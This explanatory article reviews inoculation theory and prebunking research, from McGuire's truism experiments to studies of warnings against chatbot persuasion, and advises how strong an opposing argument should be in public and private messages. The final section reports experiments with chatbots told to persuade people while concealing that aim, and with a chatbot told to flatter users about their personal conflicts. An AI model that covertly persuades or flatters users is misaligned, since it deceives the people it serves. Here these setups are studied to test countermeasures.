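# AI-Generated Counterarguments for Inoculating Audiences Against Persuasion

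## Inoculation against persuasion, and what an AI is asked to write

In the study of persuasion, inoculation means building a person's resistance to a later message by first showing them a weakened argument from the other side and refuting it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines, and *Inoculation theory* (2024), a review of the field, describes its use since then in politics, health and commerce. Inoculation is also called prebunking when it reaches people before a misleading claim does. An AI assistant (a chatbot built on a large language model) will now write the opposing argument on request.

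A county health department might expect a rumour that the measles vaccine overloads an infant's immune system, and ask an AI assistant for a 300-word article for parents that mentions the rumour and explains what is wrong with it. A campaign for a new bus lane might ask for the strongest case that a well-informed opponent could make against the lane, so that its staff can find the weaknesses in their own leaflet.

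The texts have different readers. Parents will read the health department's article. Many will meet the rumour there for the first time, and some will stop halfway down the page, so an opposing argument that is too persuasive could convince them of the rumour. Only the campaign's staff will read the case against the bus lane. They already support the lane and have asked to see it attacked, and a feeble argument would leave them as unprepared as before. A public text therefore needs a weak opposing argument with a reply attached (experiments would have to show how weak), while a private text needs a strong one. If someone leaks the case against the bus lane, however, the campaign's opponents could use it in their own leaflets.

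Only the health department wants an inoculation message in the strict sense. The campaign is doing message testing, which means finding out how a draft performs, including after its audience has seen an attack on it. Message testing can also produce an inoculation message if the staff take the best objection, cut it down to a sentence and answer it in the leaflet.

### McGuire's theory

The textbook *Communications Theories* (Severin and Tankard, 1979) introduces inoculation theory with the Korean War, in which many captured Americans apparently gave up basic beliefs rather quickly under prison-camp conditions. McGuire wanted to know how to make attitudes resist persuasion, whereas most earlier research had focused on how to change them.

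McGuire began with beliefs that nobody disputes. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) starts from the assumption that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard an argument against brushing their teeth is very sure the habit is worthwhile, but doesn't know how to respond when an authoritative article attacks it. McGuire compared such a person to one raised in a germ-free environment, who seems healthy but has no defences.

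A person who has never doubted a belief has no motive to defend it, because they see no danger to it, and no practice in doing so, according to Vinson (1978) in *Resistance to Persuasion*, a master's thesis that goes through McGuire's experiments one by one. A weakened opposing argument supplies the motive by making the person sense that the belief is open to attack, which researchers call threat. The refutation that follows gives them material for a reply and shows them how to make one. Now that they are alert, they may also look for reasons of their own over the next few days. When the attack message arrives at full strength, they have something to answer it with. In McGuire's view, a message that only gives reasons for the belief should do much less, because a reader who has never doubted the belief finds such reasons obvious and barely takes them in.

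Later researchers turned this sequence into a standard format. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, describe a conventional message that opens with a forewarning, an explicit notice that someone will challenge the reader's position. The message then uses refutational preemption, stating some of the likely challenges and answering them before the reader meets them elsewhere. In their example, a message warns teenagers that friends will press them to smoke, gives an argument the friends might use (smoking isn't really that bad) and then answers it. Forewarning is easily confused with threat, which is something the reader feels. An unexpected counterargument can produce threat without any forewarning.

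Threat has the least observational evidence of all the steps. Compton (2021) notes in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* that researchers did not measure it consistently until the late 1980s. The classic experiments could show that a preparation worked, but researchers largely had to infer why.

### The first experiment

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. They chose four health beliefs so widely shared that they called them cultural truisms: everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible, everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early, penicillin has almost always been of great benefit, and most mental illness is not contagious. Students rated each belief from 1 (definitely false) to 15 (definitely true).

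The students came to two one-hour sessions, two days apart. In the first, they worked on defences of the truisms. A supportive defence gave arguments for the belief. A refutational defence, which corresponds to inoculation, gave arguments against the belief and refuted them. In the second session, the students read strong attacks on the truisms, including one truism for which they had received no preparation.

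Severin and Tankard report an average belief score of 13.26 without any attack. An attack on an undefended truism lowered it to 6.64, which is on the "false" side of the scale. The supportive defence hardly helped, leaving belief at 7.39 after the attack, while the refutational defence kept it at 10.33. Inoculation thus prevented more than half of the drop, and this also holds with the lower starting level of 12.62 that Vinson reports. Vinson adds that among students who had not yet faced an attack, the supportive defence produced the highest belief scores of all, about 14.3. A communicator who surveyed readers straight after the message would therefore have chosen the less effective defence.

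The attacks in that experiment used the same arguments that the refutational defence had already answered, which nobody writing a public message can count on. Papageorgis and McGuire ran a second experiment in which the attack used different arguments, and found nearly as much resistance. McGuire then tested 168 Illinois students, who received defence and attack in a single session, and found less protection against new arguments. Belief after an attack with no prior defence was 9.94. With a prior refutation, it was 12.16 when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but only 9.96, about the same as with no defence, when the arguments were new. Adding a supportive message to the refutation raised belief after an attack with new arguments to 11.25.

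McGuire's explanation was that a refutation makes people want reasons for their belief, but people who have never had to defend a truism need time to find those reasons unless the message supplies them. He proposed this after seeing the data, though it does fit the earlier studies, which had left days between defence and attack. It suggests that the health department's article should say why the vaccine is safe as well as why the rumour is wrong.

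The weakened doses in this study also contained little of the opposing case. Each message was about 600 words long. The first paragraph called the belief obviously true, said that one occasionally hears misguided attacks on it, and named two of them. For the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year, one pair of objections was that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and would interfere with specialisation within the profession. The other two paragraphs refuted both objections in detail. The attack message developed the same two objections in detail and supported them with purportedly factual evidence.

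### The replication

McGuire's early papers reported too few statistics for later researchers to calculate the size of the effects, and nobody directly repeated his first experiment for six decades. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated it in *Sixty Years Later* (2023), a registered report, which means the journal accepted the study plan before the researchers collected data.

The experiment used two truisms: that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind, and that investing in education is of great importance. The researchers had McGuire's original texts for the first. Students at three Dutch universities read inoculation essays of 700 to 800 words on both truisms, supportive essays on both, or nothing. They rated their belief on the old 15-point scale immediately afterwards, and again two to seven days later after reading an attack of similar length. The analysis covered 679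 people.

| Preparation | 1961, after the attack | 2023, before the attack | 2023, after the attack | 2023, average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive | 7.39 | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Inoculation | 10.33 | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

Inoculated students lost significantly less belief than either of the other groups, as the main prediction held. But the benefit was much smaller than in 1961, partly because the attacks weakened belief far less. After the attack, inoculated students scored 0.6 of a point higher than students with no preparation, compared with 3.7 points in the original study. The inoculation essays also seem to have had a small drawback, since before any attack their readers believed the truisms somewhat less firmly than readers of the supportive essays did.

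The results differed by topic. On education, belief fell by 1.74 points among inoculated students and by 3.04 among unprepared students. On antibiotics, the topic that used McGuire's own materials, it fell by 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fransen and colleagues suggest that sixty-year-old arguments about antibiotics may no longer be credible, which is plausible but untested. The team also excluded 188 students whose initial belief was too weak, so the results describe people who were already convinced. Partly because of this exclusion, the sample fell well short of the planned 978 people.

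### Claims, techniques and audiences

Everything so far concerns claim-specific inoculation, which answers arguments about one belief. Technique inoculation teaches people to recognise a manipulation tactic wherever it appears. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study of this approach with 806 Instagram users. Treated users were 21 percentage points better than the control group at identifying manipulation in a news headline.

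Fransen and colleagues doubt that the two approaches work in the same way. McGuire's method strengthens what a person already believes about a topic, while training in techniques helps people spot an unreliable message. A person can know that a message is misleading and still be swayed by it, so evidence that people got better at spotting manipulation isn't evidence that their beliefs will hold under attack. The approaches also differ in what the writer has to include, since a message about techniques need not repeat the health department's rumour.

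Inoculation can also be passive, where people read a refutation, or active, where they write their own. McGuire and Papageorgis expected reading to work better because people are bad at defending beliefs they have never had to defend. They were right. In the figures Vinson reproduces, belief after the attack averaged between 11.1 and 11.5 for students who had read refutations and between 9.2 and 9.5 for those who had written them. Vinson also describes a later McGuire experiment in which reading worked better when the attack repeated the refuted arguments, but writing worked better when the attack brought new ones, presumably because students who had struggled to reply kept looking for answers. The psychologists Roozenbeek and van der Linden have since revived the active form for online misinformation, and Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2026), in *Inoculation Against Misinformation*,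 trace how it developed into games. An article written by an assistant is passive inoculation, but a chatbot could make it active by presenting the rumour to a parent and asking for a reply.

The last distinction is whether the audience already holds the desired attitude. Compton and colleagues make this a condition of inoculation, which is then preventive. Compton, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) report in *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* that "therapeutic" messages, aimed at people who already hold the undesirable position, can also have positive effects. Calling these messages inoculation stretches the theory, because a parent who already believes the rumour has no threatened belief in the vaccine to defend, and the refutation is an attempt to change that parent's mind.

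### Where the vaccine analogy holds

The analogy is accurate on the central point, that a small early exposure can prepare someone for a large later one. An article from the Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, quotes van der Linden and Roozenbeek as saying the aim is "to raise eyebrows (antibodies) without convincing (infecting)". The analogy also explains why supporting arguments alone do so little to protect belief in a truism, much as good food and rest will not protect a body against a virus it has never been exposed to.

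The vaccine analogy fits less well in other respects. Refuting one argument can protect a belief against different ones, whereas, as Vinson remarks, no doctor would inoculate a patient against one strain of flu to protect them from another. People can also either read a refutation or write it themselves, a choice that has no counterpart in vaccination. The psychologist Chester Insko criticised McGuire in 1967 for going beyond the biology in this way, and Severin and Tankard reasonably reply that a theory may go beyond the analogy it began with.

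The assumption of a germ-free environment is a more serious difficulty. More than 75% of McGuire's students gave his truisms the top rating, but by 1978 only a quarter of the ratings Vinson collected on brushing teeth were at the top of the scale. In a pilot for the Dutch replication, none of McGuire's original truisms reached an average rating of 13. Beliefs about vaccination and bus lanes are even further from being truisms. McGuire expected different results for openly controversial beliefs, because people who know that others disagree with them already have a motive to collect supporting arguments and may prefer to avoid a message that reminds them of the objections. Vinson describes a study by Pryor and Steinfatt that partly confirms this expectation, since supportive messages protected strongly held beliefs as well as refutations did.

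Inoculation against persuasion protects whatever a person believes, unlike a vaccine, which protects against something harmful. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had prepared the messages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. One of the beliefs he defended was that everyone needs a yearly chest X-ray, which health services stopped recommending for the general public long ago.

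## How strong the opposing argument should be

The county health department that expects a rumour about the measles vaccine has to decide how to word the rumour in its own article. Inoculation theory calls for a weakened version of the opposing argument, but an argument can be weak in three ways. It can be a poor argument that a well-informed opponent would be embarrassed to use. It can be a good argument stated in a sentence or two, without the evidence that would make it convincing. Or it can be a good argument with a refutation attached. An AI assistant asked for "a weak counterargument" could reasonably write any of these, and readers are likely to react to them differently.

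### What experimenters have meant by a weakened dose

McGuire kept the opposing arguments brief and refuted them, but he did not deliberately choose poor ones. In his 1961 study of 168 students, the defensive messages and the attack messages drew on the same objections, so the objections were equally good in both and only their treatment differed. Two of the objections to yearly check-ups were that they would encourage hypochondria and that people with new symptoms would wait for their next appointment instead of seeing a doctor at once, and a sensible person might raise either.

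Later descriptions of the method vary. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* treats the refutation as what weakens the misinformation, and allows the misinformation itself to be as strong as a conspiracy theory. It cites a climate experiment that took a similar approach. Participants first read a warning that some political actors try to mislead people about climate change, along with facts and arguments against the misinformation. They then saw the misinformation in full, and the preparation partly protected them from it. *Inoculating Resolve*, a study of New Year's resolutions, also describes an objection followed by a refutation as the most common way to weaken an attack.

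Fransen and colleagues describe the usual message as one that both presents weak counterarguments and refutes them. A writer who took this literally would look for an argument that fails even without a rebuttal. McGuire did not write his messages that way, so his results are not evidence that this approach works.

### Strong enough to provoke, too weak to persuade

According to McGuire's theory, the opposing argument has to be strong enough to make readers feel that their belief is open to attack, or they will not bother to prepare a defense. But it must not be strong enough to overturn the belief. *Inoculating Resolve* quotes McGuire's 1964 warning that the "mild dose" must not be "so strong that this pre-exposure will itself cause the disease".

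His 1961 figures give some idea of how close a dose can come to the upper limit. On a 15-point scale, students who read nothing about a truism rated it at 12.44 on average. Those who read only a refutation, with no attack afterwards, rated it at 11.30, and those who read only an attack rated it at 9.94. Taken at face value, these averages mean that mentioning two objections weakened belief almost half as much as a full attack, even with detailed refutations attached. That is probably too pessimistic, because the drop was not statistically significant and students who read a refutation and then an attack on the same points ended up believing the truism more firmly than those who read the refutation alone. Adding supporting arguments is still an easy precaution. Students who read them as well as the refutation rated the truism at 12.62 before any attack.

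On some topics in the same study, students read the full-strength attack first and the refutation afterwards. When the refutation dealt with the same objections, belief ended at 12.31, about where it would have been without an attack. When it dealt with other objections, belief ended at 9.62, no higher than with no reply at all. A strong argument can therefore do little harm if a detailed answer to it comes straight afterwards. But the students had little choice about reading the answer, because they had five minutes for each passage and had to underline the crucial clause in every paragraph. A parent who stops reading after the rumour sees only the attack, which is the best reason for keeping the rumour short in a public text.

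The lower limit is harder to find. If threat triggers the defences, messages that produce more of it should give more resistance. John Banas and Stephen Rains tested this in 2010 with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier experiments. Across 54 cases, inoculation messages protected attitudes better than supportive messages or no message. But resistance did not increase significantly with either threat or people's involvement in the topic.

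Researchers have explained the missing effect of threat in two ways. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires*, a study of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, suggests that the meta-analysis lacked the statistical power to detect the effect, and points to individual studies in which inoculation worked better on people who felt more threatened. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* favors a threshold explanation, in which a message needs enough threat to start the process but any more adds nothing. Both explanations fit the data. If there is a threshold, communicators would not have to alarm people much, but they will have little practical guidance until someone measures it.

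Threat alone is also not enough. *Inoculating Resolve* gave students a 214-word message that described the difficulties that make people abandon resolutions and offered answers to them. Its readers found the prospect of such difficulties more threatening than a control group did (3.31 against 2.66 on a seven-point scale), but they scored no higher on a second scale, which asked whether they felt motivated to defend their resolution. A week or more later, they were no more committed to their resolutions than the control group and not significantly more confident of keeping them. The message seems to have made people uneasy without making them want to argue back. The experiment is weak evidence against inoculation, because only 99 people completed it and it left the "attacks" to everyday life instead of presenting one. It does suggest that a writer should not judge whether an opposing argument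 is the right strength by how uncomfortable it makes readers.

### Experiments that varied the argument's strength

Few researchers have varied the strength of the opposing argument while keeping the rest of the message the same. Barbati, Rains and colleagues (2021) did so, and also varied the strength of the refutations. They noted that basic claims about how inoculation works had gone untested for more than six decades. On the traditional view, a weak counterargument with a strong refutation should produce the most resistance, but their results did not fit that prediction.

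This result removes the main reason for deliberately choosing weak counterarguments, because researchers looked for the advantage that the traditional recipe assumes and did not find it. It doesn't show that strong counterarguments are better.

*To Be Heard, Speaking Softly* (Gadiuta, Marshall and Franklin, 2016) reports that strong counterarguments to advertising claims had a large initial effect on existing attitudes, but that this effect quickly faded. Weaker counterarguments had a smaller effect at first but more influence over a longer period. If this also held for public health or politics, a moderately strong counterargument would have an advantage besides safety. But this is a single conference paper on a commercial topic, and advertising claims are very different from beliefs that people have held since childhood.

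The quality of the refutation may matter more than the strength of the opposing argument. *Argument refutation training as explanation for the mechanism of resistance* (2025) proposes that an inoculation message works by teaching readers, by example, how to refute arguments. The researchers compared ordinary inoculation messages with one that taught refutation as a skill. The training message produced more resistance, more confidence about answering future attacks and more conversation about the topic afterwards. On this account, the opposing argument is partly practice material, so it has to be realistic enough for readers to learn something from seeing it answered.

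### Whether the dose must match the attack

A public message can only answer one or two objections, and opponents will choose their own, so it matters whether refuting one argument also protects against others. In their second experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire found highly significant protection against new arguments, though somewhat less than against those already refuted.

Refuting an objection makes that objection less plausible, which helps only if people encounter it again. McGuire therefore attributed the protection against other objections to the search for reasons that a refutation prompts. His single-session study left no time for that search, and it found that a refutation alone gave no protection against other objections.

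The pooled evidence is more favourable than that study. Banas and Rains compared messages that refuted the arguments used in the later attack with messages that refuted different ones, and found them equally effective at reducing attitude change. That finding is an average over experiments that differ a great deal. In some, the "different" message answered other specific objections, while in others it was generic and answered nothing in particular. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*, a 2025 study, still describes the findings as mixed, since both types of message are effective but some studies show stronger resistance when the arguments match. The message about New Year resolutions was too general because it had to cover any resolution a student might make, though it had other problems too.

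The health department's article can therefore help against the strongest objection in circulation without containing it. A fair objection with a good answer can prepare readers for others. If the department knows which rumour is coming, it should still answer that one, because doing so takes no extra work and may help.

### Objections left without an answer

An inoculation message is a type of two-sided message, meaning it mentions the case against its own position. A one-sided message gives only the case in favour. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis found that two-sided messages made people more resistant to later propaganda than one-sided ones did. McGuire later ran his experiments partly to find out which element of a two-sided message was responsible.

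Most later studies of two-sided messages measure how persuasive they are, not whether the persuasion survives an attack. The results depend heavily on whether the message refutes the objections it raises. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, checked the conclusions of a 1987 meta-analysis with new experiments using 17 messages. Two-sided messages that refuted the objections were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then two-sided messages that left the objections unanswered. The order was consistent across the messages. A communicator who mentions an objection merely to look balanced, without refuting it, would therefore have done better, on average, to leave it out.

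The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled a much larger body of work in 1999. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a popular article about his review, reports that it covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants over about fifty years. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, but only if they responded to the opposing view rather than just reporting it.

These average effects are small. Researchers have pooled results for 30 choices in message design, such as whether to present one side or two, use a story or statistics, or include humour. The typical difference in persuasiveness corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10. For 28 of the 30 choices, the plausible range for the next study's result included effects in either direction. An unanswered objection makes a public message less persuasive on average, but it will not always do harm.

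Leaving an opposing argument unrefuted may even help when the audience cares about the subject. In an experiment with 185 adolescents aged 15 to 19, researchers tested messages against binge drinking and measured participants' intentions after exposure to peer pressure. Among those who considered drinking an important issue, two-sided messages led to lower intentions to binge than the one-sided message did, whether or not they refuted the objections. Perhaps these adolescents supplied the missing replies themselves. A health department cannot count on parents who have never thought about the rumour to do the same.

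### What people gain from beating a strong argument

The case for using a stronger opposing argument rests mostly on research into attitude certainty, which is how sure a person feels that their attitude is right. Two parents may approve of vaccination equally, while one is sure of that view and the other could easily be talked out of it. Certainty generally makes an attitude harder to change and a better predictor of behavior.

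In 2002 the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty asked people to argue against a message that contradicted their own attitude. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) describes two versions of the test. In one, the researchers told some participants that the message contained weak reasons and others that it contained compelling ones. In the other, the reasons really were weak or compelling. People's attitudes afterwards were similar in all the groups, but those who had argued against a strong message, or one they believed to be strong, were more certain of their attitude than those who had argued against a weak one. Resisting a weak message left certainty about the same as before. People who resist a strong message can take that as a sign that their attitude is sound, while resisting a weak one gives them little reason to think so.

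The 2023 paper reports two newer experiments. In the first, 241 students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients read the same three arguments against it. Half believed that these were the strongest arguments available, and half believed that they were the weakest. The students wrote down their thoughts, and a computer then gave everyone an invented score of 9 out of 10. Among students told that they had refuted the message very well, average certainty on a nine-point scale was 7.00 if they thought the arguments were strong and 6.12 if they thought them weak. Among those told that their thoughts strongly supported their own opinion, the arguments' supposed strength made no real difference (6.53 and 6.66). A second experiment with 287 people and another topic gave the same pattern. The gain in certainty therefore seems to come from believing that one has answered the other side, and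 it is weaker or absent when people think that they have only restated their own.

The benefit also depended on the source of the message, appearing when the source was an expert but not when it had little expertise. It appeared mainly among people who had thought carefully about the message, and people also had to notice that they had resisted it.

Resisting a message can also make people less certain of their attitude. In four further experiments, this happened to people who believed they had resisted badly, for instance because their own replies seemed weak. They kept their attitude, but their intentions followed it less closely and they were more vulnerable to the next attack. A survey taken straight after such a message could miss the damage, because the attitude itself would look unchanged. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) argues that certainty amplifies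 whatever an attitude already does. More certainty makes people more resistant if their feelings are all positive or all negative, but it can make them less resistant if their feelings are mixed, because they become more certain of that mixture.

These findings give a reason to expose people to strong arguments, but they apply poorly to a leaflet. Participants in the experiments wrote their own replies, while someone reading a leaflet is given the reply and has less reason to feel that they have refuted the argument themselves. The people who would benefit most are those who can answer a strong argument well, but a leaflet's writer can't select for them. Readers who struggle to answer the argument would be worse off than if they had never seen it.

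In some of these experiments, believing that an argument was strong was enough to produce the effect, even though the argument itself didn't change. A writer might therefore state an objection in one sentence and introduce it as the one opponents consider their best, if that is true. These experiments don't show whether readers would gain certainty from seeing someone else answer it.

### One objection written three ways

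Suppose the rumour in the county is that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine overloads a small child's immune system. An article that caricatures this claim might include the line "Some people actually believe that one jab will wipe out your baby's immune system" and then move on as though no answer were needed.

This version should persuade hardly anyone of the rumour, but it should also do little to prepare parents to resist it. Parents who already trust the vaccine learn that their opponents are foolish, but they get no sense that their own belief is open to attack and no material for a reply. Beating such a weak argument should not make them more certain either. When they later read a calm article by someone with medical credentials, it will not resemble what the department described. Adding a refutation would improve the caricature, but it would refute an argument the article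 does not make, so at best it would give the general protection that a mismatched refutation sometimes gives. Parents who share the worry may feel insulted, although none of the experiments above measured that.

A brief, fair statement might read: "Some parents worry that a combined vaccine is too much for a small child's immune system. The vaccine contains weakened forms of three viruses. A child's immune system deals with far more microbes than that on an ordinary day." The next paragraph would expand on the reply, and another would describe what measles can do to a child.

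The evidence favours this version. It has the same structure as McGuire's refutational messages, and Allen and colleagues would expect it to persuade better than an article that avoids the subject. Immediately after reading it, some readers may trust the vaccine slightly less than if the rumour had not come up, as in McGuire's data and the Dutch replication. After a later attack on the vaccine, they should trust it more than unprepared readers do. The department should expect a modest gain, since the benefit was small even among the Dutch students, who started out more convinced than many parents are.

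The full case, with no rebuttal, would fill most of a page. It might explain that a young child's immune system is still developing, list every vaccine on the schedule, quote a doctor who prefers to spread them out, and describe a child who had a high fever after an injection. (Fever is a known and usually harmless side effect.) The article would then invite parents to decide for themselves.

For most readers, a strong argument against vaccination without a detailed refutation is the same as the attack message, except that it comes from an institution they trust. In McGuire's study, an attack with no defence lowered belief in a truism by 2.5 points, and belief in vaccination is less secure than belief in a truism. A few parents who know the subject would refute the argument themselves and become more confident in their view. Others would try, find their answers weak, and be easier to persuade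 next time. If a detailed refutation followed directly and everyone read it, most of the damage might disappear, as it did among students who read the attack before the reply. But the result would be about the same as with the brief version, and the department would have printed a page of good arguments against its own programme.

### Knowing the strongest attack without printing it

A public message therefore does not need the strongest opposing argument available. The brief version carries less risk, and a refutation can protect against arguments it does not mention. Researchers also have not shown that using a stronger argument produces more resistance, though few have tested this, so that could change.

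The writer of the message, however, needs to see the objection in full. A writer who has seen only the one-sentence version cannot tell whether the refutation will hold up when the reader meets the full objection later. For example, the reply about three weakened viruses addresses the general worry about overload, but not the concerns of a parent who has read that the schedule includes many other vaccines in the same period, or of one whose child had a fever last time. A writer who had read the full case first would know to add a sentence on each of these concerns, or to choose a different objection for the article.

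Someone drafting an inoculation message with an AI assistant can first ask privately for the best case a well-informed opponent could make, then write a refutation that holds up against it, and only then reduce the objection to a sentence that opponents would recognise as their own. Asking for "a weak counterargument" at the start skips the first two steps and will probably produce a reply to an argument nobody was going to make.

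## Whether a warning or a lesson in techniques can replace the argument

If a more general preparation protected parents equally well, the health department would not have to state and answer the rumour about the measles vaccine, and nobody would need an AI assistant to write the case against the vaccine. The department could instead warn parents that someone will try to persuade them, tell them that a source is unreliable, or teach them to recognise manipulation on any subject.

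### Where the sense of threat comes from

A conventional inoculation message already opens with a forewarning, so researchers can ask what the rest of it adds. Compton and Ivanov (2012), in *Untangling threat during inoculation theory–conferred resistance*, found that both an explicit forewarning and the counterarguments with their refutations produced threat. Follow-up tests suggested that the forewarning may contribute the most. Asking people to think about the threat they had felt also seemed to make them more resistant to later attacks, though this was a by-product of the study's design.

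A forewarning can't simply replace the opposing argument, because threat motivates people to defend a belief but isn't enough to protect it. The students who read about failed New Year's resolutions felt threatened but became no more committed. A warning alone should therefore work best on people who already have reasons for their view and only need a prompt to use them.

### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

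Experiments on AI persuasion offer a good test because researchers can warn people about a chatbot without telling them anything about the topic. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers presented the conversation as campaign outreach and instructed the chatbot to use facts and evidence to persuade people, without revealing that it was trying to do so.

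One group received no notice. A second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. The label was in line with the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to tell users when they are dealing with an AI.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, by 13.1 points among those who saw only the label, and by 6.3 points among those who read the instructions. The label probably failed because people learned nothing new from it. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found a similar result for written messages. Policy messages shifted opinion by nearly 10 percentage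 points on average, and labels naming a human or an AI as the author made no significant difference, although almost everyone who saw a label believed it.

People who had read the chatbot's instructions reported arguing against it more and found the conversation more manipulative. They were not significantly angrier, and they did not end the conversation early. But they thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, so an honest campaign may hurt itself by disclosing its intentions.

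A much vaguer warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told participants in four sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with a chatbot that argued against their position, or in a random direction if they had started near the middle of the scale.

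Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no detectable difference. The evidence from that experiment is fairly thin, however, because the general warning alone narrowly missed statistical significance.

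These are large proportional effects for so little text. In the Dutch replication of McGuire's first experiment, much longer inoculation essays reduced the average fall in belief by 37%. The comparison favours the warnings, because people talked to the chatbot straight after reading them, while the Dutch students read the attack days after the essay. Still, a warning right next to an attempt at political persuasion seems to reduce its effect about as much as an inoculation message does.

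Neither experiment shows that a warning would work as well for the health department. Orchinik and Rand note that their topics were contested, with reasonably compelling arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose issues on which chatbots had been persuasive before. They also note that people may get used to such notices, and that the truthfulness of a notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on the organisation that writes it.

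### Less trust, but much the same influence

Other warnings have made people trust a chatbot less without making it less influential. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same banner with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

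Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. But warned participants were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the warnings didn't change, or that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt it affects them.

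A simpler difference is that the chatbots in the political experiments argued against people's opinions, which gives a suspicious person something to resist. A flattering chatbot takes the user's side, so users would have to argue against themselves to discount what it tells them. A warning gives them no arguments for doing this and little reason to try.

Discrediting a source in advance has had similarly disappointing results. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans on trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The researchers picked this theory because people tend to have heard of it without knowing much about it or having a firm opinion.

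In the first experiment, participants read a one-sided article that ChatGPT had written in favour of the theory. Some first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI tools reproduce human biases and sometimes produce false information. These participants trusted AI-generated text less afterwards, but the article influenced their answers about economics as much as those of people who had read no warning. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no detectable effect on either measure.

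The second experiment gave the warning a better chance of working by matching it to the deception in the article. The article now contained fabricated evidence, such as a professor's research supposedly showing that tax incentives for technology start-ups had raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The warning, now 301 words long, explained that AI tools can invent statistics and studies and attach them to real or fake experts. Trust fell again. The article's influence also fell a little, but the drop was not statistically significant.

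Other participants read a 77-word correction after the article instead of a warning before it. The correction stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. It significantly reduced the article's influence. But the difference between the correction and the warning was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that correcting people afterwards works better than warning them beforehand. It shows more clearly that the two together worked better than either alone. People who received both answered much like people who had never seen the misleading claims.

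Spearing and colleagues think that the warned readers lacked the knowledge to find the flaws in the article. That seems plausible, since a reader can know that AI tools invent experts without knowing whether this professor is invented. Discrediting a source after people have read its claims has sometimes worked better. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), which Spearing and colleagues cite, reports experiments in which pointing out a source's conflict of interest or poor record reduced people's reliance on misinformation.

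### A view to defend

Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because a warning about a source has worked on another economic topic. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, then tried to talk them out of the belief over three rounds of conversation.

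Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder message and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which therefore reduced persuasion by 28%. The stronger message also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. A notice that AI models can be biased, without naming a direction, reduced persuasion less than either message.

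The transcripts suggest this was because people who had read the stronger message wrote more and argued more with the chatbot than the control group did. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that the effect depended on how much people said they knew about the topic.

A better explanation may be that these participants already held the belief ChatGPT was arguing against, and the message gave them a partisan reason to keep it. Spearing and colleagues had chosen a topic on which few people had a firm opinion, so even a suspicious reader had little to defend. This would fit inoculation theory, which is about protecting attitudes that people already have. It does not fit every result, though, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that disclosing the chatbot's intentions worked better on people who initially opposed the policy than on those who already favoured it.

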